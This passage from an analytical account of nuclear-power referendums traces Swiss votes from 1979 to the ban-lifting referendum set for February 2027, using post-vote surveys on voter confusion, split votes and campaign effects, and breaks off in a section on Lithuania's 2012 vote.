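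The researchers counted a vote as mistaken only if it contradicted both the voter's own explanation and their view of the listed arguments. By this test, 15 percent of No voters and 4 percent of Yes voters had voted against their own intentions. For an initiative to ban tobacco and alcohol advertising, on the ballot the same day, the figures were only 3 and 2 percent.

The likely reason is that opponents of nuclear power had to vote Yes. The initiative's official title was "to safeguard popular rights and safety in the building and operation of nuclear installations", and voters who reacted to the title instead of the proposal could easily vote No to oppose the installations. Opponents of a reactor in Austria had won three months earlier by voting No, and news of this may have added to the confusion, although the researchers did not ask about it. The error affected 35 percent of voters who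 had only been to primary school and none of those with a university education.

Moving 15 percent of the 965,927 No votes to the other side would have reversed the popular result:

920,480 + 0.15 × 965,927 ≈ 1,065,369 Yes votes, or 56.5 percent of the total.

But some Yes voters had also erred. Moving 4 percent of the original Yes votes, about 36,800, to No lowers the Yes share to 54.5 percent.

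The 15 percent comes from only 264 No voters. If they were a simple random sample, the true figure could be about 11 to 19 percent, and the figure for Yes voters about 2 to 6 percent. Even if only 11 percent of No voters and as many as 6 percent of Yes voters voted in error, correcting those votes would have given the initiative about 51.5 percent. Sampling error alone is therefore unlikely to change the conclusion about the popular vote.

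The cantons are harder to judge, because the sample was too small to measure errors in each of them. If 15 percent of No voters and 4 percent of Yes voters had erred in every canton, correcting those errors would have given the initiative about 20 of the 23 cantonal votes. With the less favourable rates of 11 and 6 percent, it would have won at most 11½, half a vote short of the 12 it needed. The rates must also have varied between cantons, if only because education levels did. The researchers said that correct voting would have secured a majority of voters, but rightly left open whether it would have secured a majority of cantons.

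Some of the 15 percent may also have voted as they intended. A person could dislike reactors, agree with most of the arguments against them and still vote No because they thought it wrong for one canton to overrule the country. Checking the answers twice made such cases rarer but could not rule them out. Still, the official margin was so small that only about one in six of these votes would have had to be real mistakes to change the popular majority, or two in five after allowing for the errors of Yes voters.

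Yes voters most often cited danger to people and the environment, a reason given by 45 percent. Only 11 percent mentioned the right of local people to decide, although that was the centre of the proposal. Of the No voters, 40 percent said the country needed the energy, and just 6 percent said nuclear plants were safe. Only one No voter out of 264 cited the rule about eligible voters, which had been prominent in the government's case. Most people evidently voted on nuclear power itself and paid little attention to the new licensing procedure.

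### A political decision before the technical one

Under the 1959 act, permits depended on technical conditions alone. A company that met them could build a plant whether or not the country needed its electricity, and politicians had no say. An expert commission had been working on a replacement since 1975, but a full revision would take years, so the government proposed a temporary law with the most urgent changes (Menzi 2010, *Die Rechnung geht auf*).

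The law added a new first step, the general licence, which required proof that Switzerland needed the electricity from a proposed plant. The government had meant to make this decision itself, but parliament rewrote the draft law and took over the decision. Parliament could now reject a plant that met every technical requirement because it thought the plant unnecessary. A licence also depended on a guarantee that the plants would pay for the safe and permanent disposal of their waste, and anyone could raise objections. The test of need applied even to Kaiseraugst, Graben and Verbois, which already had site permits.

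Some of the most determined opponents of nuclear power, including the group that had campaigned against Kaiseraugst, thought the law too weak and collected signatures for an optional referendum. They wanted to stop all building until the full revision. The larger parties supported the law, and so did the electricity industry, which had opposed the draft at first but changed its position because the February initiative had shown what the alternative might be. The campaign was quiet, even though the Three Mile Island accident had happened less than eight weeks before the vote.

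On 20 May 1979, 68.9 percent of voters accepted the law on a turnout of 37.6 percent. Only the canton of Jura rejected it. The Yes vote reflected a wish for better regulation more than confidence in reactors. GfS's *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 20. Mai 1979* (1979) reports that 41 percent of Yes voters wanted better control or thought the old law inadequate, while 19 percent said the country needed nuclear power. Only 10 percent of all respondents fully agreed that an accident like the American one could not happen in Switzerland.

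Many people again misunderstood the proposal. Of those who voted Yes, 58 percent thought the law required voters to approve new plants, and nearly half thought it made operators liable without limit. Both provisions had been in the failed February initiative but were not in the law.

The February calculation cannot be repeated for these errors. The belief that voters would get a say was just as common among No voters, at 59 percent, so correcting it might have changed votes in either direction. Someone who wanted a popular vote on each reactor could still prefer this law to the old one, which let companies build as many plants as they liked. The 69 percent Yes vote is good evidence that voters wanted tighter rules but poor evidence that they wanted parliament to have the final say.

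### The defeats of 1984

In December 1981, opponents of nuclear power submitted a more direct initiative. It would have stopped any further plant from entering service and banned the replacement of existing ones, according to the Bundesversammlung's *Bundesbeschluss über die Volksinitiative «für eine Zukunft ohne weitere Atomkraftwerke»* (1984), parliament's decision to put it to a vote. Nuclear power would have been phased out as the existing plants wore out. The last one would close in 30 to 40 years, according to a campaign leaflet against the initiative, *2x NEIN im Interesse einer gesunden Volkswirtschaft* (1984).

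A second initiative on the same ballot called for a new energy policy that would be secure, economical and environmentally friendly. In its booklet, the government opposed both initiatives as exaggerated, too intrusive and a danger to the energy supply (Bundesrat, 1984). It told voters that the two served the same goal and should both be rejected.

On 23 September 1984, the nuclear initiative won 45.0 percent of the vote and the energy initiative 45.8 percent, on a turnout of 41.7 percent, according to GfS's *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 23. September 1984*. Both had less support than the local veto of 1979. Gerber, a chronicler of Swiss politics, notes that the division between left and right had hardened, and that the earlier initiative would not have ruled out nuclear power permanently. Some of the 1979 initiative's supporters may therefore have wanted a say without wanting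 a ban.

In the parliamentary debate recorded in the Nationalrat's *Zukunft ohne weitere Atomkraftwerke* (1984), President Leon Schlumpf accepted that the votes were implicitly a plebiscite on the planned Kaiseraugst plant, but insisted that far more was at stake. Parliament approved the plant's general licence in 1985, but nobody built it, and its backers gave it up for good in 1989. Parliament's approval had not made the plant acceptable to the people around Basel, who had voted against nuclear power by wide margins in 1979.

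Politicians also read too much into the 1984 result. In December 1985, a parliamentary committee opposed a proposed moratorium of several years, partly because voters had just refused to prohibit further plants (Bundesversammlung, 1985). But people who reject a permanent ban may still want a pause, and within five years a majority of Swiss voters approved one.

### A building stop but no phase-out

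The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 set off two new initiatives. A committee from north-western Switzerland, supported by some 200 organisations, proposed one of them, a ten-year moratorium on general, construction, commissioning and operating licences for new nuclear facilities. A facility counted as new if it did not have its federal construction licence by 30 September 1986, so the five working reactors could continue. Menzi (2010) recounts in *Denkpause statt Sofortausstieg* that the initiative was aimed first at Kaiseraugst, but the committee kept it going after that project ended because the Graben and Verbois projects were still possible.

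The Social Democrats' initiative would have gone further, forbidding new and replacement plants and closing the existing ones "as soon as possible". Like Lines 1 and 2 on the Swedish ballot of 1980, it set no date for the closures. The initiative's committee said in the voters' booklet that Switzerland could replace all its nuclear electricity by 2030 if it exported less, used energy more efficiently, promoted renewable sources and banned electric storage heaters. According to Menzi's *Trotz der Katastrophe von Tschernobyl* (2010), the government called this a "dangerous illusion".

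Nuclear plants produced about 40 percent of Switzerland's electricity, and their supporters warned of dependence on imports and damage to industry. Opponents of nuclear power relied on a group of experts who had studied energy scenarios and in 1988 set out the conditions under which a phase-out might work. The government also opposed the moratorium, arguing that ten years without building would cut the country off from technical progress.

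On 23 September 1990, voters accepted the moratorium by 946,077 votes to 789,209 and rejected the phase-out by 915,739 to 816,289, according to the Bundesrat's official count (1991). The moratorium won 19½ of the 23 cantonal votes. It was only the tenth initiative to succeed in the hundred years that initiatives had existed.

Most voters voted the same way on both proposals. In Buri and Schloeth's survey (*Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 23. September 1990*, 1991), 266 people reported voting Yes to both and 191 No to both. Another 83 had accepted the moratorium but not the phase-out. Only 9 had accepted the phase-out but not the moratorium. That combination is hard to justify, so the low number suggests that far fewer people than in 1979 had confused Yes with No. The titles probably helped, since one simply read "Stop the building of nuclear power plants".

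Voters who split their vote decided the outcome, because without them the moratorium would have failed along with the phase-out. The 83 in the survey made up 15 percent of its voters, but the real share was probably smaller, because the official results for the two initiatives were 7.4 percentage points apart, against 13.5 in the sample, and far more people claimed to have voted for the moratorium than actually had. Compared with other voters, this group had a larger share of men, people under 40, and people on the centre-right with no attachment to a party.

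The table shows what percentage of each group agreed with some of the statements Buri and Schloeth put to them. The middle column covers only 83 people, so its figures could be off by about ten points.

| Statement | Yes to both | Moratorium only | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power is too dangerous at present, and we need a pause for thought | 93 | 64 | 31 |
| Radioactive waste cannot be disposed of safely | 88 | 73 | 54 |
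| A phase-out is feasible within 20 to 25 years | 87 | 45 | 22 |
| We will continue to depend on nuclear power as demand grows | 14 | 60 | 88 |
| The economic consequences of a phase-out would be unbearable | 12 | 52 | 77 |

The middle group leaned towards the opponents of nuclear power on its dangers and towards the supporters on the consequences of doing without it. A moratorium suited these views because it avoided the risks of new reactors without giving up electricity that the country already used. The group's views may well have been consistent, even though each side in the campaign could find half of them illogical.

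The voters' reasons fit this pattern. Of those who voted for the phase-out, 53 percent said nuclear plants were unsafe and 30 percent mentioned waste. Supporters of the moratorium more often mentioned time, and 23 percent wanted to use the ten years for research into other energy sources. Opponents of both initiatives mainly feared an electricity shortage. Few voters named Chernobyl itself, which came up in 7 percent of the answers for the phase-out and 2 percent of those for the moratorium.

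The phase-out probably lost some support because its text set no date. Of the people who could describe the proposal, 37 percent thought it meant leaving nuclear power immediately. Buri and Schloeth suggest that a date might have won over part of the middle group, since almost half of them considered a phase-out feasible within 25 years and had still voted No. About 50,000 voters, roughly one in eighteen of those who rejected the initiative, would have had to switch for it to win a popular majority. A clear date could perhaps have persuaded that many, but the initiative would also have needed five more cantonal votes.

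### The regulator in the background

The nuclear regulator played little visible part in these votes, since none of the five proposals was about whether a particular plant met the technical requirements. Menzi's accounts of the campaigns don't mention either side using the regulator's findings.

Voters heard about safety mainly from the government. In its 1979 booklet, the government said that existing law already secured the necessary protection, but it gave no core damage frequency or other estimate of how likely an accident was. In 1990, it argued that nuclear power posed smaller risks to health and the environment than fossil fuels did. This was more useful because voters could see what risks they might be accepting instead. The 1988 expert study examined whether the country could manage without reactors, so it dealt more with the consequences of avoiding the risk than with the size of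 the risk.

The official assurances of safety persuaded few people, even among those who voted with the government. Just after the vote of February 1979, only 26 percent of No voters fully agreed that nuclear plants were safe and no more dangerous than other sources of energy. No voters had helped defeat the initiative because they worried about the energy supply and, in the researchers' interpretation, saw a possible accident as the lesser evil.

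Later surveys measured directly whether Swiss voters found the risks of nuclear power acceptable. In 1986, soon after Chernobyl, 25 percent did and 61 percent did not. By 1990 the figures were 32 and 54 percent, but 52.9 percent voted against a phase-out that year. Turnout explains some of this difference, since nonvoters told Buri and Schloeth that they would have supported the phase-out by a narrow margin. But some voters evidently thought the risk too high yet were unwilling to bear the cost they expected from a phase-out.

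## Switzerland 2003 to 2027: votes on operating life and on the ban on new reactors

The moratorium on building reactors that Swiss voters accepted in 1990 expired in 2000. Voters rejected closing dates for existing reactors in 2003 and 2016, but in 2017 they accepted a law that banned new ones. Parliament decided in June 2026 to lift the ban, but opponents collected enough signatures to force a referendum, which will take place on 28 February 2027.

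### A popular vote on every old reactor

In 1999 an association called Strom ohne Atom ("electricity without nuclear power") submitted two initiatives, with the support of about 30 environmental organisations, the Social Democrats and the Greens. The first, also called Strom ohne Atom, would have closed the two reactors at Beznau and the one at Mühleberg within two years of the vote, and Gösgen and Leibstadt after thirty years of operation (Menzi 2010, *Zeitbombe oder Wirtschaftsmotor?*). The government would also have had to avoid replacing nuclear electricity with power from fossil fuels.

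The second initiative, MoratoriumPlus, would have stopped the licensing of new plants for another ten years. According to *Kein zweiter Erfolg für AKW-Gegner* (Menzi 2010), it would also have introduced a rule that a reactor could run beyond 40 years only if parliament passed a decree permitting it, and citizens could have forced an optional referendum on the decree. Each extension would have lasted ten years at most, and to get one, the operator would have had to report how far the plant had aged and what safety measures it planned.

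Under MoratoriumPlus, Beznau 1, the oldest reactor, which started in 1969, would have needed its first extension in 2009. If the owners of all five reactors had applied every time, parliament would have made eight such decisions by the end of 2024, each open to a national vote. Voters would have had a report on the old plant's condition before deciding. The failed initiative of February 1979 would instead have let the neighbours of a planned plant decide whether to accept it.

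Supporters of the initiatives called the ageing reactors time bombs. The business federation economiesuisse spent 12 to 15 million francs campaigning against them. Opponents argued that the economy depended on nuclear power and could not replace it so quickly. The government opposed both initiatives, although Moritz Leuenberger, the Social Democratic energy minister, showed some sympathy for MoratoriumPlus.

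On 18 May 2003, 66.3 percent of voters rejected the closing dates and 58.4 percent rejected MoratoriumPlus. Only Basel-Stadt accepted both, and neighbouring Basel-Landschaft accepted MoratoriumPlus with 50.2 percent. In Aargau, which had three of the five reactors, 23.4 percent voted for the closing dates.

Few people seem to have noticed that MoratoriumPlus offered them a vote on old reactors. After the referendum, Blaser, van der Heiden and colleagues asked roughly 1,000 citizens what the two initiatives had proposed (*Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 18. Mai 2003*). Of those who had voted, 36 percent could not describe MoratoriumPlus, compared with 17 percent for the other initiative. The common answers did not include a vote on running a reactor past 40 years. The closest was a vote in ten years' time on extending the construction moratorium, which 18 percent of voters mentioned.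 The Swiss had decided nine proposals that day, so some people may have understood the initiative when they voted and forgotten it by the interview.

The survey also found that 57 percent of people who rejected both initiatives agreed that Switzerland needed no further nuclear plants because it already produced too much electricity. In 1990, only 20 percent of opponents had agreed. Blaser and colleagues call it a paradox that MoratoriumPlus still failed, and suspect ignorance was the cause, since 31 percent of its opponents could give no reason for their vote. But a person can think new plants unnecessary and still see no need to forbid them in the constitution, especially when nobody is proposing to build one. Another 11 percent of opponents called the moratorium a mere postponement.

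The initiatives also lost support in the centre and on the right, where many of the votes for the 1990 moratorium had come from. The share in favour fell from nearly half in 1990 to 30 percent in 2003 among supporters of the Christian Democratic People's Party, and from 44 to 13 percent among supporters of the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

Safety was the most common reason for wanting closing dates, mentioned by 45 percent of those who voted for them. Of those who voted against, 49 percent said that nuclear power was necessary, was safe or had no alternative. The researchers put these three answers into one category, so the figure does not show how many people believed the reactors were safe. The two sides differed more clearly on the economic consequences of a phase-out, which 72 percent of people who rejected both initiatives thought would be unbearable, against 9 percent of those who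 accepted both. Only five people in the survey gave the climate as a reason for rejecting the closing dates, although opponents had stressed in the campaign that reactors emit no carbon dioxide.

### Who decides under the Nuclear Energy Act

The government had prepared a new Nuclear Energy Act as its answer to the two initiatives. Parliament passed it in March 2003, two months before the vote, and it took effect in February 2005. A company that wants to build a reactor needs three licences under the Act:

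| Licence | Who decides | What the decision covers | Can citizens force a national vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General licence (Articles 12 to 14 and 48) | The government, then parliament | The site, the purpose, the type of reactor and its approximate size | Yes, with 50,000 signatures |
| Construction licence (Articles 15 to 18) | The energy ministry | The detailed design and its safety | No |
| Operating licence (Articles 19 to 21) | The energy ministry | Whether the finished plant meets the requirements | No |

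The nuclear regulator gives its expert opinion at each step and supervises the plant afterwards. Since 2009 the regulator has been the Swiss Federal Nuclear Safety Inspectorate (ENSI).

Under the temporary law of 1979, parliament made the final decision on general licences, although most of the law's supporters had thought that voters would. The 2003 Act made parliament's approval of a general licence subject to an optional referendum. The general licence is the first licence a plant needs, so voters would decide on a site and a rough description of the plant. ENSI would have examined the site by then but would not yet have seen a detailed design.

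The Act has no comparable provision for old reactors. It allows operating licences without an end date, so a plant may run for as long as it meets the safety requirements. The owner decides whether to keep it running, and ENSI decides whether it is safe enough. There is no later decision on which citizens could demand a vote, as there would have been under MoratoriumPlus.

### What ENSI found at three sites

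In 2008 the electricity companies applied for general licences for three new plants. Two would replace the old reactors at Beznau and Mühleberg, and the third would be built at Niederamt, near the Gösgen plant. ENSI (2010) describes the Mühleberg project as a light-water reactor of about 1,450 megawatts, plus or minus 20 percent. One such plant would have had more capacity than Mühleberg and both Beznau reactors combined, which was about 1,100 megawatts.

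To judge whether the three sites were suitable, ENSI studied the dangers from earthquakes, floods, nearby industry and transport routes, according to a fact sheet on its appraisals. For Beznau, this included extreme floods on the river Aare. ENSI finished the appraisals in the autumn of 2010 and found nothing at any of the sites that was likely to prevent construction, as reported in World Nuclear News' *Safety OK for new Swiss nuclear*. But it wanted further clarification, above all on earthquakes, before the companies applied to build. In its annual report, *Aufsichtsbericht 2010* (2011), ENSI called all three sites suitable in principle and stated that every region proposed for a deep underground waste repository met the safety requirements. In 2003, most Swiss voters had thought that nobody could dispose of the waste safely.

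A second expert body, the Federal Nuclear Safety Commission (KNS), reviewed ENSI's work and agreed with it. Because the land around the sites was densely populated and intensively used, KNS also recommended that the builders do everything possible to ensure that even an accident with severe core damage would very probably not require drastic measures outside the plant. Sweden's government had set a similar aim when it required filtered vents in 1981.

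In these appraisals, the regulator saw no reason to refuse the applications at the first step, but it did not establish that the new reactors would be safe, since the companies had not yet submitted designs. The government and parliament would have decided next, and a referendum would very probably have followed. Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government suspended all three applications. Later that year, the government and parliament decided in principle to phase out nuclear power.

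ENSI had published no new finding against the Swiss sites in those few days. Fukushima was still relevant evidence about the danger of flooding, but the politicians acted on it before the regulator could work out what it meant for Switzerland.

### The closing dates of 2016

Soon after the accident, the Green Party launched a new initiative to ban new plants and limit existing ones to 45 years of operation. Beznau 1, Beznau 2 and Mühleberg would close in 2017, Gösgen in 2024 and Leibstadt in 2029. The government opposed the initiative and instead offered its Energy Strategy 2050, a package of laws that would ban new reactors but let the old ones run. According to Gerber, centrist politicians had supported much of the strategy but refused to back the initiative because they thought it left too little time.

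According to the Swiss Parliament's summary of the debates, members convinced that the reactors were safe voted against the initiative, and those with doubts voted for it. They were therefore making a judgment that Swiss law assigns to ENSI. They had reason to, because the initiative would have replaced ENSI's continuing judgment with a fixed age limit.

ENSI had asked parliament for a stronger law so that it could supervise the plants better. One proposal would have required operators to submit a plan for long-term operation once a reactor reached 40 years, but both chambers rejected it. Supporters of the initiative cited the rejection in their campaign, arguing that only fixed shutdown dates could stop financially weak owners from running their plants until they wore out.

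A closing date may shut a sound reactor, and an owner who knows the date has less reason to spend money on improvements in the last years. A safety test works only if the regulator has the legal power and the courage to close a plant when the owner would lose a great deal. Parliament's refusal to strengthen the test made the case for a closing date somewhat better, but did not show that 45 years was the right age for closure.

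ENSI, the nuclear regulator, was already using its existing powers. Beznau 1 had been idle since March 2015 while ENSI examined irregularities in the steel of the reactor vessel, and did not restart until 2018. Supporters of nuclear power could see the long shutdown as proof that supervision worked, while opponents could see it as proof that the reactor was too old.

Opponents of nuclear power also warned about the financial effects of an accident. Rechsteiner (2016), a paper by a former Social Democratic member of parliament from Basel, points out that the value of Swiss shares and property would collapse after a serious accident, because many large companies have assets close to the plants. Pension funds and the funds for dismantling reactors and storing waste hold such shares, so the country could lose much of its savings just when it needed them to pay for the damage.

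Opponents of the initiative concentrated on the three closures planned for 2017. *Die Wirtschaft sagt Nein zur extremen Ausstiegsinitiative* (2016), from the business federation economiesuisse, called them a "chaotic immediate shutdown" that would make electricity less secure and more expensive. If the three reactors ran 85 percent of the time, they would produce about 8.2 terawatt-hours a year. That was about 14 percent of the 58 terawatt-hours that Switzerland used in 2015, according to *Atomausstiegsinitiative* (2016), a fact sheet from the energy ministry, UVEK. One of the three was already out of operation, and the owner of Mühleberg had already announced that it would close that plant in 2019, which it did. The closures would still have been a considerable loss to make up within about a year, but calling them chaotic was an exaggeration.

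On 27 November 2016, 45.8 percent voted for the initiative, on a turnout of 45.3 percent. It won six of the 26 cantons: the two Basels, Geneva, Vaud, Neuchâtel and Jura. The two Basels have half a vote each, so this gave it 5 of the 23 cantonal votes, and it needed 12. It would have won a majority of voters if about 100,000 of the 2.4 million who voted had switched sides.

### How support fell during the campaign

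In early autumn, the initiative had looked likely to win a majority of voters. *Behavioral and Institutionalist Perspectives on Preference Formation in a Contested Political Context* (Rinscheid, 2019) includes a study with Rolf Wüstenhagen based on interviews with the same people before and after the campaign. These repeated interviews can show who changed their minds, unlike separate polls of different people.

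The researchers drew their sample from a market research panel of nearly 70,000 people and matched it to the voting population of German- and French-speaking Switzerland by region, gender, age, education and party. They questioned 1,216 people between 10 and 19 October 2016, and 1,014 of them answered again in the five days after the vote, starting one hour after the polls closed. In the second round, 45.7 percent reported voting Yes, almost exactly the actual result. However, 88 percent said they had voted, nearly twice the real turnout, so the sample probably overrepresented people with a strong interest in politics.

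In October, 61.2 percent of the sample supported the initiative. Rinscheid and Wüstenhagen compare this with the final result and estimate that support fell by 15.4 percentage points, or nearly 370,000 voters, within eight weeks. The comparison slightly overstates the change, because the October figure includes people who later did not vote or left the study. Among the 886 people who reported how they voted, 527, or 59.5 percent, had been in favour in October. Support within this group fell by about 14 points, or roughly 330,000 voters. The change also took less than eight weeks, because the first interviews were held five and a half to seven weeks before the vote.

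Of the 527 initial supporters, 379 voted Yes and 148 voted No. To explain the difference, the researchers measured three things in both rounds:

- **Perceived risk.** People said how far they agreed with four statements, for example that they worried about the risks of Swiss nuclear plants, or that the use of nuclear energy burdened future generations.
- **Perceived benefit.** Four more statements dealt with matters such as the standard of living, the stability of the grid and independence from other countries.
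- **Affect**, meaning a good or bad feeling about something. People wrote down the first thought or image that came to mind at the words "nuclear energy", then rated their feeling about it from −3 to +3.

The researchers combined the answers on risk and benefit into scores between 0 and 1. The table shows the averages for the two groups.

| | Stayed in favour, October | Stayed in favour, after the vote | Switched to No, October | Switched to No, after the vote |
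|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Perceived benefit | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Affect | −0.97 | −1.98 | −0.97 | −0.42 |

According to these figures, the two groups had the same views in October and diverged during the campaign. The people who switched came to see nuclear power as less risky and more useful. Those who stayed in favour of closing the reactors came to see it as riskier and less useful, and their views changed even more.

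The researchers estimated that higher perceived benefit made a switch more likely and higher perceived risk made it less likely, with benefit having about twice the effect. Feelings had no separate effect once the model included risk and benefit, but they were closely related to both. People with bad feelings about nuclear power saw more risk and less benefit. Rinscheid and Wüstenhagen interpret this as the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people first sense whether they like something and then judge its risks and benefits to match.

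One problem with this explanation is that the second interview took place after the vote. People often adjust their opinions to fit a choice they have already made, so some of those who voted No may have decided afterwards that reactors were not so dangerous. The researchers say they cannot be certain that the changes in perception caused the switch.

The second problem is that, in the researchers' models, a person's risk or benefit score in October did not help predict the same person's score after the vote. The researchers take this as evidence that a campaign can easily change people's perceptions. But it is hard to believe that people who were unusually afraid of reactors in October were no more likely than others to fear them six weeks later. Voting intentions in the same survey were far more stable. About 72 percent of initial supporters voted Yes, compared with 7 percent of everyone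 else. A mistake in matching the October scores to the right people would explain why those scores predicted so little, although the study reports no such mistake. Such a mistake would not undermine the fall in overall support or the large differences between the groups after the vote, but the possibility of one weakens the evidence that individuals changed their view of the risk.

### The argument about imported coal power

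The most effective argument against an early phase-out may have been that Switzerland would replace its reactors with electricity from German coal. After the vote, researchers asked people whether they agreed that an early phase-out made imports of "dirty coal power" imminent. For each additional point of agreement on a five-point scale, initial supporters were about 6 percentage points more likely to have switched sides, after adjusting for the other measures. Those who switched also disliked coal more than nuclear power, and both they and those who did not switch felt very positive about solar power.

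Rinscheid and Wüstenhagen attribute this to the asymmetric dominance effect, which psychologists have found in shoppers and diners. Suppose a customer prefers crème brûlée to tiramisu, and the waiter then mentions an orange sherbet that is clearly worse than the tiramisu in some respect. The customer does not order the sherbet, but switches to the tiramisu because it now looks better by comparison. Similarly, the initiative's supporters had presented a choice between nuclear and renewable energy, and its opponents made nuclear power look like the lesser evil by adding coal.

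The comparison with the dessert menu is not quite right, because a customer can ignore the sherbet, whereas coal power was a possible consequence of voting Yes. People who cared about the climate had good reason to take it into account. The researchers concede that a temporary rise in coal imports was possible. Germany produced about 40 percent of its electricity from coal at the time. If Switzerland had replaced the 8.2 terawatt-hours with average German electricity, about 3.3 of them would have come from coal, or 6 percent of Swiss consumption. The real share could have been higher, since coal plants might have supplied most of the extra demand, or close to zero if Switzerland had saved energy or imported from elsewhere. The survey cannot show whether voters who changed their minds over this were misled by the presentation or had learned something relevant.

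### What the newspapers printed

The coal argument was prominent in the press. In *Business Power in Noisy Politics*, Rinscheid (2020) analysed 395 articles about the initiative, published in 22 Swiss newspapers between 5 September and 20 November 2016. Each time a person or organisation commented on an argument, Rinscheid recorded who they were and whether they accepted or rejected it. The articles contained 1,440 such statements by 269 people and organisations, with 689 for the initiative and 751 against.

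The opponents most often argued that the timetable was too hasty (104 statements), that Switzerland would import coal power (97), that a phase-out would cost too much (78) and that it would endanger the electricity supply (63). Supporters talked mainly about the risks of nuclear power (173), but they also denied that the supply was in danger (120) and called nuclear power uneconomic (106).

In the survey after the vote, people's agreement with each of the six most common arguments helped predict how they had voted. Once the analysis included these arguments, party preference did not improve the prediction. People who lived within 20 kilometres of a reactor were more likely to vote No, as were people with more education, while those under 35 were more likely to vote Yes. Again, the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. Agreeing that the timetable is too hasty is almost the same as opposing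 the initiative, so this answer would be expected to predict a No vote.

Rinscheid argues that the electricity companies used their importance to the economy to change the result. Voters depend on these companies for power, so they take the companies' warnings about shortages seriously, and centre-right parties made the warnings more credible by repeating them. Rinscheid maps who used the same arguments and finds two separate camps, one of which includes both the large electricity companies and the centre-right parties.

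The map cannot show who took an argument from whom. Other opponents also made more statements than the companies. Axpo, which owned all or part of three of the four nuclear plants, made 50, compared with 138 from the Christian Democrats, the energy minister's party, and 77 from the Liberals. These parties had favoured nuclear power for decades and could have thought of the arguments themselves. The study does show that newspaper readers often met the companies' concerns, and from several sources, but not how the vote would have gone without them.

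### The ban of 2017

Six months later, on 21 May 2017, 58.2 percent of voters accepted the new Energy Act, the first part of the Energy Strategy 2050. It added Article 12a to the Nuclear Energy Act, forbidding general licences for new nuclear power plants. Existing plants may run as long as they are safe. Since the law also promoted renewable energy and energy saving, the result does not show exactly how many voters wanted the ban.

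This time, Axpo, Alpiq and the association of electricity companies supported the law, which passed. Only the Swiss People's Party and some smaller business groups campaigned against it. Rinscheid argues that business could not bring about another defeat because it was divided. The law also restricted the companies much less, because it let them keep all their reactors and banned only new ones, which they had no immediate plans to build.

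The ban won 12 percentage points more of the vote than the closing dates had. Different people took part in the two votes, but many voters must have wanted to keep the old reactors and build no more. The 1990 result and the 2003 survey had already shown a group with this view. Together, the two decisions meant that Swiss nuclear power would end when the last reactor wore out, with no fixed date.

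### Lifting the ban

The policy lasted nine years. A popular initiative called "Stop the Blackout" demanded that the constitution guarantee a secure electricity supply and that Switzerland allow new nuclear plants again. The government responded with a law that would simply lift the ban, and parliament approved it in June 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026).

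On 6 October, opponents handed in 131,793 signatures for an optional referendum, more than two and a half times the number they needed (Helfenberger, 2026, *Referendum gegen neue AKW steht*). Three weeks later, the government set the vote for 28 February 2027. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027*, the Swiss People's Party, the Liberals and business representatives are behind the original initiative and say they are happy with the law. The Greens, Social Democrats and Green Liberals oppose it.

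The Centre party, the successor to the Christian Democrats, was divided. On 28 November 2026, its delegates decided in Winterthur to recommend a No, which Rosch (2026), in *Atom-Showdown in Winterthur*, called surprising. Among opponents of closing dates in 2016, the Christian Democrats had been the most active in the press. Both positions are consistent with the 2017 compromise, which the party had supported and which kept the old reactors and ruled out new ones.

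A poll from the spring pointed to a close result. The research institute gfs.bern questioned 1,015 eligible voters between 23 March and 15 April 2026, on behalf of the association of electricity companies. SRF's *Atomkraft*, a report by the public broadcaster, gives the main figures:

- 50 percent were in favour of the law that lifts the ban, and 44 percent were against it.
- 55 percent supported the Blackout initiative, up from 46 percent a year earlier.
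- 59 percent thought it made sense to build nuclear plants of a new generation.
- 79 percent wanted the existing plants to keep running for as long as they were considered safe.

The margin of error was 3.1 percentage points for a single figure and about 6 points for the gap between 50 and 44 percent, so the lead was barely larger than chance could produce. The electricity industry paid for the poll, which is a reason to check the wording of the questions closely, but not to dismiss the results. The poll took place before parliament had decided and long before the campaign. In 2016, a majority of about 60 percent had turned into a defeat within about six weeks.

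Urs Bieri of gfs.bern attributes the growing support to worry about the electricity supply. Many people doubt that renewable energy will be enough and are looking for alternatives. In the poll, 45 percent named a secure supply as their highest priority in energy policy, ahead of the climate and prices. Bieri adds that doubts about the safety of nuclear power remain, so the country is still split in half. If he is right, fear of an electricity shortage has grown since 2017, while fear of reactors has not fallen much.

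It is uncertain whether anyone would build a plant if the law passed. The head of production at BKW, the former owner-operator of Mühleberg, said in October that new reactors were "not realistic" in Switzerland under present conditions. She expected the cost to be near the upper end of estimates of 10 to 40 billion francs. Nein zu neuen AKW's *Abstimmung am 28. Februar 2027* (2026), a press release from the alliance that collected the signatures, quotes her as proof that nobody needs the law. The alliance also argues that a new plant would take at least twenty years to start producing electricity and that taxpayers or electricity customers would have to pay for it.

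After a Yes vote in February, a company would still have to choose a site and apply for a general licence for any particular reactor, and ENSI would have to examine the site again. If the government and parliament then approved the plant, 50,000 citizens could demand another vote, which would be the first national vote on a single Swiss reactor.

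## Lithuania, Bulgaria, Kazakhstan and Taiwan: votes on building or restarting reactors

Since 2012, Lithuania, Bulgaria, Kazakhstan and Taiwan have held votes on building new reactors or restarting old ones. Lithuanians voted No. Most of those who voted in Bulgaria, in Kazakhstan, and in Taiwan in 2025 and 2026 chose Yes. Taiwan's 2025 ballot made a Yes conditional on a finding by the nuclear regulator, which no ballot in Austria, Sweden, Italy or Switzerland had done.

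### Three votes on a new plant

Lithuania closed its Soviet-built Ignalina plant at the end of 2009, as it had promised when it joined the European Union. The government wanted the Japanese company Hitachi to build a replacement at nearby Visaginas. On 14 October 2012, the day of a parliamentary election, Lithuania held a consultative referendum on building a new nuclear plant. On a turnout of 52.6 percent, 62.7 percent voted No and 34.1 percent Yes, and the remaining ballots were invalid. The Social Democrats, who had pushed for the referendum from opposition, won the election and let the project stall, and in 2016 the government shelved it. In 2008, by contrast, a large majority had voted to keep Ignalina running, although turnout of about 48 percent fell just short of the required half. Voters may have objected more to paying for a new plant than to having one.

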